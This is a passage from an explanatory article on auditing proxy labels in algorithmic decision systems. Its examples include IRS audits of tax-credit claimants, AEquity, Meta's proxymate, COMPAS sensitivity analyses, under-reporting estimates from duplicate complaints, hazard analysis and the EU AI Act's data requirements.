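The last term comes from the random audits. Suppose the IRS audits 3 per cent of a group, and a fifth of those audits find about $5,000 in unpaid tax. If random audits show that a tenth of the whole group underpaid by that amount, those people's chance of being audited is 0.2 × 3 per cent / 0.1, or 6 per cent. The researchers did this calculation and found that Black claimants had the higher audit rate at every level of underpayment.

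The researchers then tested other ways of choosing whom to audit. They started with 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and kept the taxpayers who had claimed the credit. They ranked these claimants by each of four outcomes and selected the top 1.45 per cent of each ranking, matching the IRS's actual audit rate for this credit. Two rankings used the true amounts, which no tax authority would know in advance, and two used a model's predictions.

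| Outcome used for ranking | Black claimants selected | Other claimants selected | Average underpayment per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All underpaid tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

Ranking by all underpaid tax would reverse the racial gap. The claimants who underpaid most had usually hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Large overclaims of credits usually involved a child who did not meet the rules, such as one who had not lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year. These errors were more common on Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black taxpayers contribute, because a person generally cannot claim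 an unmarried partner's child.

The IRS has said that its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and the last row of the table comes close to the actual audit rates. Congress does not require the agency to prioritise overclaimed credits. A model trained on them gives no weight to hidden income except where it increases a credit, so its training target leaves out most of the largest underpayments.

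Part of the gap would remain even if overclaimed credits were the right target. Ranking by true overclaims produces a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while ranking by predicted overclaims produces one of 1.75, so the model's errors widen the gap. One possible cause is missing information about fathers. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing for 53.6 per cent of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9 per cent for other claimants.

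### Whether tax is missing, or how much

A label can record whether someone underpaid their tax or by how much. Suppose one person has a 90 per cent chance of owing an extra $300, and another has a 20 per cent chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts whether someone underpaid ranks the first person higher, but a model that predicts the amount ranks the second person higher, because the expected amounts are $270 and $4,000.

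*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of label strongly affects who gets audited. When the label was whether someone had underpaid their taxes, more flexible models moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

The evidence on race is mixed. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) describes an early version of the tax study, in which predicting whether someone had underpaid by at least $100 led to more audits of Black taxpayers, and predicting the amount led to more audits of others. In the 2024 version, the effect depended on which underpayments the label counted. Compared with predicting the amount, predicting whether someone had underpaid raised Black claimants' audit rate relative to others' when the label covered all underpaid tax, but lowered it when the label covered only overclaimed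 credits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore conclude that the choice between predicting whether someone underpaid and predicting how much does not explain the actual gap in audit rates.

Changing the target to all underpaid tax would make audits more expensive. The IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other claimant. If it used the predicted rankings to choose whom to audit, the average audit would find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax and cost at most about $350 more. But the agency has a limited number of trained examiners, so it would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first.

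### AEquity: comparing candidate labels

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare labels using a small sample before building the full model. The method, AEquity, is based on the idea that if a label means the same thing for two groups, the people it marks as high-risk should look similar in both. If high-cost Black patients are sicker than high-cost White patients, the two sets of records will differ.

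AEquity measures this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The network trains on samples of increasing size from each group, and its errors shrink as the samples grow. AEquity fits a curve to the errors and uses the way it bends to estimate how many examples the network needs. The result, AEq, is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 means that one group needs twice as many examples as the other. For each candidate label k, the gap is:

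Gap(k) = |AEq(group A, k) − AEq(group B, k)|

AEquity favours the label with the smallest gap. The researchers tested it on 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, using the three labels from the 2019 hospital study. Among patients with high total costs, the gap was 0.47, so one group needed almost 40 per cent more examples. Avoidable costs also produced a significant gap. For chronic conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the gap could have been zero. AEquity therefore favoured chronic conditions, as the 2019 study had. Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant gaps, but the gap for chronic conditions was still the smallest.

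The answer was already known in this test, and a small gap between the groups does not show that a label is valid. If doctors missed half of all illness in both groups, the groups might look equally easy to learn, leaving little or no gap. An accurate label could also produce a gap if the groups really differed in the illnesses they had.

In the researchers' analysis of a national health survey, the gap between Black and White people was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, so the method favoured the five-year label. But both labels record deaths, and a hospital that needs to know who may die within a year cannot use the five-year label just because its gap is smaller.

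Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that auditors cannot identify the cause of a gap from AEquity alone, and that replacing a distorted label may require expensive work by experts. The method can help an auditor decide which labels to investigate first, but someone still has to check those labels against a better measure.

### Proxymate: when a good fit misleads

Companies also use proxies when the real outcome takes too long to arrive or experts can label only a few cases. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe free software from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for testing such proxies against a trusted outcome. It divides the checks into four levels:

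| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with a trusted label resemble the whole population? |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the trusted outcome case by case? |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right average or total? |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold in other periods, places or experiments? |

A proxy can fit a labelled sample well and still fail on cases outside it. Suppose 30,000 of a platform's million accounts run scams. Users have flagged 20,000 accounts as suspicious, and experts mostly review those. A classifier that is good at recognising flagged scams but bad at recognising the rest can match the experts' labels well while missing many of the platform's scams.

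| | Flagged accounts | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scam accounts | 8,000 | 22,000 | 30,000 |
| Scam accounts the classifier catches | 7,200 | 1,100 | 8,300 |
| Accounts experts review | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Scam accounts among those reviewed | 3,200 | 45 | 3,245 |
| Reviewed scam accounts the classifier catches | 2,880 | 2 | 2,882 |

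The classifier catches 89 per cent of the scam accounts that experts reviewed but only 28 per cent of all scam accounts. The reviewed sample also suggests that 32 per cent of accounts are scams, when the true figure is 3 per cent.

Proxymate can correct for this by giving each reviewed account a weight:

w(X) = share of accounts like X in the population / share of accounts like X in the sample

In the example, each reviewed account from the unflagged group would represent 490 accounts, and each from the flagged group would represent 2.5. The estimate for most of the platform would depend on 45 scam accounts, so a few mistakes by the experts could change it greatly.

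Meta had a similar problem when it tried to measure scams on a messaging platform. Experts labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, and most of the labels came from a queue of suspicious content. They classed 31.9 per cent of the labelled accounts as scams, but weighting to correct for this selection reduced the estimate to 3.0 per cent. Of three candidate proxies, one agreed well with the experts on the unweighted sample but caught only 17.3 per cent of scams after weighting. The other two caught 31.6 and 30.1 per cent. Meta rejected all three and began work on combining several measures. The weights varied so much that the 3.0 per cent figure is only a best estimate. Meta also altered the published figures to protect confidential data, while preserving their relative sizes.

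A standard correction would not have solved the problem. It adds the proxy's average error in the labelled sample to the proxy's estimate for everyone:

Corrected estimate = proxy for everyone + (trusted outcome in sample − proxy in sample)

The correction lowered the first proxy's estimate from 13.9 to 10.7 per cent. This was still more than three times the weighted figure, because the correction assumes that the labelled sample represents the population.

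Meta also rejected every candidate proxy for the quality of advertisements. A planned personalisation model needed the real quality measure linked to individual users, but Meta could not make that link because its data were anonymised. Rejecting the proxies prevented Meta from deploying a model trained on biased outcomes.

A proxy can also be useful despite failing some of the checks. Meta wanted to predict revenue after subtracting unpaid bills, a figure it can't know for more than 60 days. The proxy failed some checks because its predictions for individual customers were too noisy, but in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, it correctly showed whether a change had raised or lowered revenue. Meta now uses the proxy to judge the direction of an effect and waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact size.

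### When the better measure has gaps too

The better measure in an audit is usually another proxy. The playbook warns that blood pressure readings exist only for patients who come in to have it measured. Proxymate treats the experts' labels as correct, so if the experts fail to recognise a new kind of scam, a classifier that also misses it could pass every check.

The results of ordinary tax audits would be a particularly poor standard. The IRS conducts most of these audits by mail and generally rejects a claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that people who fail to reply are not necessarily ineligible, and that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers. A model trained on these results could partly predict who does not reply. The random audits are more thorough, although they can miss some hidden income.

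Checking a proxy against a better measurement also finds only the harms that somebody decided to measure. The IRS typically freezes a taxpayer's refund during an audit, and about two-thirds of audits of credit claimants begin before it has paid the refund. All four rankings in the tax study measure money owed to the government, so they give no weight to this delay. Tax audits can also discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for, and a study of claimants will not count those who stop claiming the credit.

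## Checking a proxy when the outcome of interest cannot be observed

Sometimes no better measurement exists. Nobody can list the crimes that never led to an arrest, or watch a rejected applicant do the job. An auditor can still check whether a model predicts something it should not, work out how much label error would overturn a conclusion, or estimate the missing events from other records. These methods replace the missing outcome with assumptions that the data can rarely confirm.

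### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Allegheny County's developers checked whether their scores predicted cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. Coston turns this kind of check into a formal test. The auditor names one or more permitted outcomes, such as law school grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. The auditor starts by assuming that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permitted ones. The model passes only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption.

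A score built to predict grades is not a probability of being White or a woman, so the auditor first calibrates it separately for each outcome. Using a separate set of people, the auditor finds what share of those with a given score had high grades, what share were women, and so on. This shows how much information about each outcome someone could recover from the score. The auditor then compares the resulting probabilities with the facts about each person, as in this invented example:

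| Outcome | Probability based on the score | True for this person? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High first-year grades | 60% | Yes | 0.40 |
| High overall grades | 62% | Yes | 0.38 |
| Passed the bar exam | 95% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Is a woman | 44% | Yes | 0.56 |

Gender has the largest error, so it ranks fourth of four for this person. If the model predicted all four outcomes equally well, gender's average rank would be about 2.5. To see whether a higher average could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles each person's four errors at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The model passes if the shuffled averages are almost never as high as the real one. If there is only one permitted outcome, the auditor uses a standard test for paired data to compare each person's two errors.

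Coston tried this on a model that used undergraduate grades and admission test scores to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 per cent of people and the best-predicted for 2.4 per cent. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed for race. Without the calibration step, both models would have appeared to pass.

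The race result is hard to interpret because about 93 per cent of the people in the data were White. After calibration, a random score would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being White. Its error for each White person would be 0.07 on race but about 0.5 on first-year grades, since half of the students were above the median. Race would therefore rank ahead of first-year grades for nearly every White person, even though the score contained no information about race.

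Other evidence shows that the ordinary model's score contains such information. Its AUC, which does not depend on group sizes, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, so the large White majority may explain its result.

Coston calls a result that falls short of a pass "indiscriminant" and stresses that it is inconclusive. The model may predict race better than success, or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't. Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the result persists, the developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict rather than keep adjusting the model until it passes.

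The results for COMPAS, the risk score used in Florida, were also inconclusive. The permitted outcome was rearrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The p-value was close to 1 for age and 0.0255 for race. Because Coston ran two tests and wanted to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5 per cent, the smaller p-value had to be no more than 0.025. COMPAS narrowly missed that threshold on race, and would have passed if race had been the only test.

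Passing the test would have shown only that the COMPAS score predicts rearrest better than it predicts race, not that it predicts crime. Coston acknowledges that a model can pass even when its permitted outcome is a poor proxy. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend.

### How much label error would change the answer

Sensitivity analysis calculates how many wrong labels would overturn a conclusion about fairness. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied it to the dispute over COMPAS. They allowed for "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being rearrested. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that everyone rearrested had reoffended, and that the records were accurate for Black defendants but not for White ones. Their method also works without the assumption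 about Black defendants.

For every 1,000 White defendants in ProPublica's data, 394 had a recorded new offence. COMPAS had rated 206 of these people medium or high and 188 low. Of the 606 with no recorded offence, it had rated 142 medium or high and 464 low. Suppose another 120 had reoffended without an arrest, which would make the White reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black rate of 51 per cent. If COMPAS had rated h of those 120 people medium or high, the true rates would be:

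False alarms = (142 − h) / (606 − 120)

Missed reoffenders = (188 + 120 − h) / (394 + 120)

Correct warnings = (206 + h) / (206 + 142)

Nobody knows h, but it must be between 0 and 120.

| | False alarms | Missed reoffenders | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, all 120 rated low | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, the 120 rated like recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
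| White, all 120 rated medium or high | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

ProPublica's finding holds in every version of this test. Even with equal reoffending rates, Black defendants would have more false alarms and White defendants more missed reoffenders. Northpointe's defence holds up less well because it relied on warnings being about equally reliable for both groups, and the figure for White defendants could be anything from 59 to 94 per cent. If the records also missed Black reoffenders, the figures for Black defendants would become ranges too, and ProPublica's finding might no longer hold.

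A smaller error than this could undermine the claim that COMPAS was well calibrated. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS might fail a standard calibration test if 4 per cent of White defendants were hidden recidivists, depending on those defendants' scores. If 7 per cent were, it could fail whatever their scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make it fail if all of them had a score of 8.

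Label error can also make an unbiased model look biased. The same researchers built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. Of the 31,607 White offenders in the data, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded (6.9 per cent of all White reoffenders), the apparent bias could disappear. A developer who adjusted the model to remove the apparent bias without considering unrecorded offences might make it less fair.

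These limits show the range of possible values but not which values are likely. Extra assumptions can narrow the range, but a wrong assumption gives false confidence. The third row of the table, for example, assumes that hidden recidivists had the same mix of ratings as recorded ones, which fixes the rate of missed reoffenders at 48 per cent. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others to see which ones determine the result. They wrote software that calculates the limits for many combinations of fairness measures and data problems.

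In tests on 14 datasets often used in fairness research, small amounts of error could make many fairness measures uninformative. One model was designed to have equal error rates for two groups on an income dataset. If up to 5 per cent of labels were wrong and 5 per cent of the population was missing, the true gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. Comparisons of selection rates, such as those in New York City's hiring audits, were more robust because they don't use the outcome.

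### Correcting for several problems at once

Sensitivity analysis shows how wrong a conclusion might be. Causal modelling aims to correct the predictions, which requires more knowledge of how the records were produced. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) addresses together three problems that researchers usually treat separately: labels may be wrong, the decision may change the outcome, and past decision-makers may have treated some kinds of people differently from others.

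The problems interact. The researchers reanalysed data from the 2019 hospital study and found that the errors in the cost label depended on whether a patient was in the care management programme. Among patients without high medical need, 64 per cent of those in the programme had high costs, compared with 37 per cent of those outside it, probably because closer medical supervision generated more bills. A correction based on the average error would therefore be wrong for patients in the programme.

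Guerdan and colleagues' method estimates the risk under each decision separately. Let a be the share of people without the outcome of interest whom the record wrongly counts as having it, and b the share of people with it whom the record misses. For people with characteristics x who received a given decision:

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − b) × P(Y* = 1 | x) + a × P(Y* = 0 | x)

Solving for the true risk gives:

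P(Y* = 1 | x) = (P(Y = 1 | x) − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the recorded rate is 40 per cent, a is 10 per cent and b is 30 per cent, the true rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent. The method builds this correction into training. It also gives more weight to people who rarely received the decision in question, so the training data resemble the whole population.

To estimate a and b, the developers need two facts from outside the data. They could use a group known to have no risk, where any recorded case must be an error, and a group certain to have the outcome, where any missing case must be an error. The true rate in the whole population, perhaps from a medical study, can replace either one.

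The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. The table shows accuracy with 60,000 cases for three combinations of a and b.

| Method | a = 0, b = 40% | a = 20%, b = 20% | a = 40%, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| True labels, but ignores the effect of decisions | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Allows for decisions, but ignores label error | 51% | 75% | 62% |
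| Corrects both, with a and b known | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Corrects both, with a and b estimated | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| Ideal model trained on the true outcome | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The full correction came close to the ideal when the researchers supplied the correct error rates, but it lost between five and ten percentage points when it had to estimate them. In the middle column, it did worse than ignoring label error because the error rates were equal in both directions. Equal rates do not move the best cutoff between high and low risk, so there was little to correct.

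A false assumption did more damage in a test using data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon. One version of the method assumed that some people were certain to develop a chronic condition, but the highest estimated risk was only about 85 per cent, and the method performed poorly. The researchers could discover this because they had the original labels and had added the errors themselves, whereas a real developer would not have the true outcomes to check against.

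The method also assumes that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that everyone had some chance of receiving each decision. It allows the proxy's error rates to differ between decisions, but assumes they are the same for everyone who received the same decision. Label bias between racial groups violates this last assumption, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining their method with others designed to handle such bias.

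Causal reasoning can also clarify how much a fairness check on a proxy reveals. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Black and White patients with equal scores have equal heart damage, but can measure only their blood pressure, which causes damage, and a substance that damaged hearts release into the blood. Suppose also that both links work the same way in each group. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, show that the two measurements support different conclusions:

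| Measurement | Groups differ at equal scores | Groups do not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Substance released by damaged hearts | Heart damage differs too | Inconclusive |
| Blood pressure | Inconclusive | Heart damage does not differ either |

If the substance is a poor indicator of damage, for example, it may not reveal a real difference between the groups. If the proxy itself is biased between the groups, passing the check can be a bad sign, as it was with cost in the 2019 hospital study.

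### Estimating reporting rates from duplicate complaints

Records sometimes contain clues about what is missing from them. If a city receives few complaints about fallen trees from a neighbourhood, either few trees have fallen or few people are reporting them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations by counting how often several people report the same problem.

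The first complaint shows that the problem exists. Any further complaints before the city inspects it show how quickly residents report a problem of that kind. If complaints arrive at a steady average rate λ, the estimate is:

λ = number of further complaints / total time between first complaint and inspection

The average delay between a tree falling and the first complaint is then 1/λ. The estimate of λ leaves out the first complaint, because the city only knows about problems that have received at least one.

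Suppose each of two neighbourhoods reports 60 fallen trees, and the time between first complaint and inspection adds up to 300 days in each. Residents of neighbourhood A make 60 further complaints and residents of neighbourhood B make 20. The reporting rate is 0.2 a day in A and 0.067 in B, so the average delay is 5 days in A and 15 in B. Suppose also that a tree stays on the ground for 10 days if nobody reports it. The chance that someone reports it in that time is:

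1 − e^(−10λ)

This is 86 per cent in A and 49 per cent in B, so the 60 reported trees in each neighbourhood imply about 69 fallen trees in A and 123 in B. A model trained on the city's records would still treat the two neighbourhoods as equal.

The researchers studied complaints about street trees to New York City's parks department from June 2017 to June 2020. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens, after adjusting for the type of problem and other details. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and a larger White share of the population. People also reported dangerous problems faster than minor ones. The researchers checked their method using storms, for which they knew roughly when the damage had happened. The parks department has used the estimates to inform its decisions.

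The same team found large differences between neighbourhoods in more than 900,000 reports to Chicago's transport and water departments, so the method might help with the potholes and water leaks discussed earlier. It requires the city to record duplicate reports and match them to the right problem. It also assumes that one complaint does not change the chance of another, which would be wrong if people didn't call because they knew a neighbour had. The method would not work well for burglary, since one victim normally makes one report.

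For some problems, a city can also use inspections. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combined 9.6 million complaints about 139 types of problem with about one million government inspection ratings, which covered only five types. The model trained on both predicted better than one trained on complaints alone. However, inspections that depend on complaints will have the same gaps. Rodent inspections, for instance, include both scheduled visits and responses to complaints, and the data do not show which are which.

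### Looking for harms that have no data

None of these calculations can find a kind of harm that nobody has thought to include. Engineers face a similar problem with new aircraft and chemical plants. They cannot wait for accidents to learn what might go wrong, so they use hazard analysis, a structured search for possible harms based on how a system works.

One method is system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, and examine each action someone can take. They consider what would happen if the action did not occur when needed, occurred when it was harmful, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough. For PG&E's decision to cut off power in dangerous weather, part of the result might look like this:

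| What goes wrong | Possible harm | Included in a count of ignitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays on in a dangerous wind | A falling branch starts a fire | Yes |
| Power goes off when there is little danger | Food spoils and businesses close | No |
| Power goes off without warning | Someone who needs a breathing machine has no time to find another power source | No |
| Power returns before crews check the line | A damaged wire starts a fire | Yes |
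| Power stays off too long | Backup batteries run out | No |

The last column shows which harms a model trained on ignitions would not account for. Analysts need to know the network and its customers to fill in the table, but they do not need failure records. The table does not show how often each harm occurs, and it may omit harms the analysts did not think of.

Incident reports can add to the list. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report dangerous mistakes, including those that did not end in an accident. The AI Incident Database has collected public reports of harm involving AI since 2020. A single report can reveal a new kind of harm, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how common that harm is, just as complaints are a poor guide to the number of fallen trees. Some victims never report the harm because they do not know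 a model affected them. For example, a patient whom software leaves out of a care programme may never learn that the programme exists.

Interviews can reach some of these people and the staff who use a model. Guerdan and colleagues cite research with child welfare workers, who paid attention to immediate threats to a child's safety while their tool predicted longer-term outcomes. The mismatch came from how the label was defined, so testing the tool's accuracy against that label could not have revealed it.

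People can also notice problems that the figures don't capture, as two doctors did at St George's and some of OpenAI's testers did with the GPT-4o update. These cases don't show how reliably people notice such problems, and their reports help only if the organisation is willing to act on them. Once someone has identified a harm, the organisation can begin to record it and test its models for it.

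### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to state what they assume their training and test data measure and represent, including the assumption that connects the data to the outcome of interest. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, deciding who qualifies for public benefits and assessing the risk of reoffending. Developers must also look for biases in the data that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act.

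When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds of system listed above.

Article 10 does not prescribe a method for finding bias. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "data bias profile" to help fill this gap. The profile would accompany a dataset and measure how well each group is represented, how far the labels may be biased against a group, and how accurately the other inputs predict group membership. The "proxies" in the title are these predictive inputs, or proxy features, not proxy outcomes.

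To test how much each problem matters, the researchers first damaged the training data of seven existing datasets in controlled ways, then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They imitated label bias by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. A model's true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom it correctly identifies. The table shows how many percentage points lower this rate was for women than for men.

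| Change to the training data | Predicting high income | Detecting disease in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| 80% of women removed | 9 | 3 |
| All women removed | 21 | 6 |
| 20% of women's positive labels changed | 21 | 9 |
| 80% of women's positive labels changed | 52 | 40 |

Changing a fifth of the women's positive labels did at least as much damage as removing every woman from the training data. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. Collecting more data about a group may therefore do little good if the new labels contain the same bias. Label bias generally did more harm when the other inputs strongly revealed group membership. In the COMPAS data, where the other inputs revealed race only weakly,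 even changing every positive label for Black defendants did not widen the gap.

These experiments treated the original labels as correct. The COMPAS test data still recorded rearrest, so the results show the effect of adding bias to the labels, not how much bias the labels already contained.

The profile looks for existing label bias by comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, on the assumption that biased labels make one group harder to predict. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that a real difference between groups could produce the same pattern, and they do not say how large a gap should cause concern. The profile can also miss serious bias. In the opening example, where the two groups had reporting rates of 90 and 50 per cent, the model separated the recorded cases perfectly in both, so the profile would show no label bias. It would also miss any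 harm that the label leaves out altogether, because it uses only the information already in the dataset.
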